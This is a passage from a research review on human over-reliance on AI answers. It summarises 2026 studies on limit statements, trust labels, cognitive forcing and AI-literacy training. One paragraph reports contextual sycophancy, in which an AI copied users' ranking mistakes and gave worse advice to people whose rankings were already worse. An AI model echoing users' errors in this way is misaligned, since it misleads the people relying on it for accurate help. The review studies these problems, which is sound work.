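The researchers also gave people different sets of 15 predictions, some more accurate than others, to separate the effect of the performance people saw from the effect of what they were told. They measured how far each person's trust in the predictions was from several measures of the AI's performance, such as its accuracy. The set of predictions accounted for about 31% of the variation in this distance, and the introduction for about 3% more. The statement of limits made a reliable difference in three of the six comparisons for trust, and in four of six for people's estimates of accuracy. Whether the examples were strong or weak made no difference.

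The researchers conclude that people's experience with the AI matters more than what they are told about it. The 31% figure probably overstates the effect of experience, because the distance being measured depends partly on the AI's performance. Even if everyone had given every prediction a trust rating of 70, some people would have been closer to the truth than others just because they saw different predictions. The set of predictions accounted for 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves and the introduction for another 5.4%, so the two mattered about equally.

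Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is not surprising because participants didn't find out whether each prediction was right. Jones and colleagues found that people adjusted to a chatbot's record only when they learned the right answers. The 15-case study measured trust, not reliance, so it can't show whether anyone would have acted on a wrong prediction.

### Trustworthiness labels on products

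Trustworthiness labels could inform people before they choose a chatbot. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people in Germany and Austria imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Some had a traffic-light label, with green for high trustworthiness, yellow for intermediate and red for low. People trusted products with green labels most and those with red labels least, and they trusted products without a label about as much as those with yellow labels. Advertising slogans made no difference, with or without a label.

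The experiment shows that people understand such labels and believe them. But Pfeuffer assigned the labels at random, and says that objective criteria for awarding them don't yet exist. Participants were told that the colours summarised seven European Commission criteria for trustworthy AI, including privacy, so a chatbot could earn a green label for handling data well and still be unreliable on medical questions.

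A label for a whole product also can't show which of its answers are wrong. But it could help people choose between chatbots, because even leading models differ widely in how often they guess at questions they can't reliably answer. A label based on that rate would be more useful to a buyer than a general score for judging whether to believe an answer.

### Making people think first

Another approach, which researchers call "cognitive forcing", is to interrupt people before they accept an answer. A system might make users commit to their own answer before it shows the AI's, or ask them why the AI might be wrong. According to *AI Watchdog*, in tasks with a single decision, these measures have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have.

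Forcing measures don't always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, in which three such measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. They were least effective with people who don't enjoy thinking hard. Shaw and Nave found that such people also followed a chatbot's wrong answers more often, so the people who most need these measures may benefit least from them. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing measures can make automation bias worse, according to some studies. It also mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors, who stop paying attention when a system interrupts them too often.

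The extra effort can also frustrate people and slow them down. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which the measures that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. The hints Bo and colleagues tested were a mild form of cognitive forcing, because people had to work out the answer themselves. The hints made people better at sticking with their own right answers, but took significantly more time.

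If a pause takes 20 seconds and a person asks 30 questions a day, the pauses add up to 10 minutes a day. If the chatbot is wrong once in 50 answers, the person would spend more than 16 minutes on pauses for each wrong answer encountered, even if every pause led to the right decision. A chatbot could reduce this time by pausing only on questions where an error would be harmful, but it would have to recognise them.

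Thinking more doesn't necessarily make people better at judging their own decisions. Bo and colleagues had everyone answer alone before seeing the AI's advice. In some conditions, people's confidence still rose more after they wrongly followed or ignored the advice than after they chose correctly. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites research in which people relied on AI more sensibly when their confidence in their own answers better matched their accuracy. Feedback on their own accuracy might therefore help more than reminders that the AI can be wrong.

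### Training in AI use

Training takes time only once, and people can use what they learn with any chatbot. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop in a French school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models work and fail, and practised improving questions and judging replies. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but three of the prompts left out important information.

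The 76 pupils who had attended the workshop used the incomplete prompts 51.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the 40 pupils who had not. They used the complete prompts almost as often as the others (74.4% and 79.2%). They seem to have been better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, but the data can't rule out that the workshop made them more likely to reject any suggestion. When pupils did use an incomplete prompt, those who had attended asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Their final answers were also modestly better.

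This kind of training could help with a problem Bean and colleagues found in medical conversations, where people left out symptoms the chatbot needed. The workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources, so it is less helpful when a complete question gets a fluent but false answer. The school assigned whole classes by timetable, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Nobody knows whether the effect lasted beyond two days.

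Better prompting can reduce a chatbot's tendency to repeat a user's mistakes. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, then discussed their rankings with an AI. People with worse rankings got worse advice. After participants were trained in prompting, the AI copied fewer of their errors but still copied some. Everyone received some training, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

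Higher AI literacy scores are weaker evidence that training works. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people learned about language models by role-playing as one in training. Afterwards, they rated their own AI literacy higher than the 133 people in a control group rated theirs. But trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, by 0.43 and 0.37 points, perhaps because both had read about AI's limits. Neither result shows whether the training helped anyone recognise a wrong answer, and people who overestimate what they have learned might check answers less.

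Longer courses don't guarantee better habits either. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 87 university educators to build and test chatbots, then compared their tests with more than 17,000 messages. The educators adopted techniques the course provided templates for but rarely used the others. They tested routine questions and seldom revised their chatbots, and their tests missed 74% of the ways users later tried to misuse them.

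### Which AI the remedies were tested on

| Remedy | Source of the answers | How people saw them |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged wording | Microsoft Copilot, 2023 | Prepared in advance |
| Confidence labels | Simulated AI | Scripted |
| Explanations and sources | ChatGPT and Perplexity, 2024 | Prepared in advance |
| Passages or AI explanations | GPT-OSS-20b | Prepared, with planted errors |
| Disclaimer, highlighting and hints | GPT-4o | Prepared in advance |
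| Statement of limits | Skin-lesion classifier | Prepared in advance |
| Trustworthiness labels | None | Imaginary products |
| School workshop | Mostly GPT-4o mini | Live conversation |

None of these experiments used a leading model of 2026. The closest is the used-car experiment with GPT-5.1, in which explanations didn't help people catch the model's mistakes. Of the studies in this table, only the school workshop let people ask a chatbot their own questions.

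Experimenters have a practical reason to script a chatbot's answers. If a model is wrong on 2% of answers, researchers must show people about 20,000 answers to observe 400 decisions about wrong ones. Planting errors requires far fewer answers, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those a current model makes. Irons and colleagues had to plant errors because all 15 answers their model first produced were correct.
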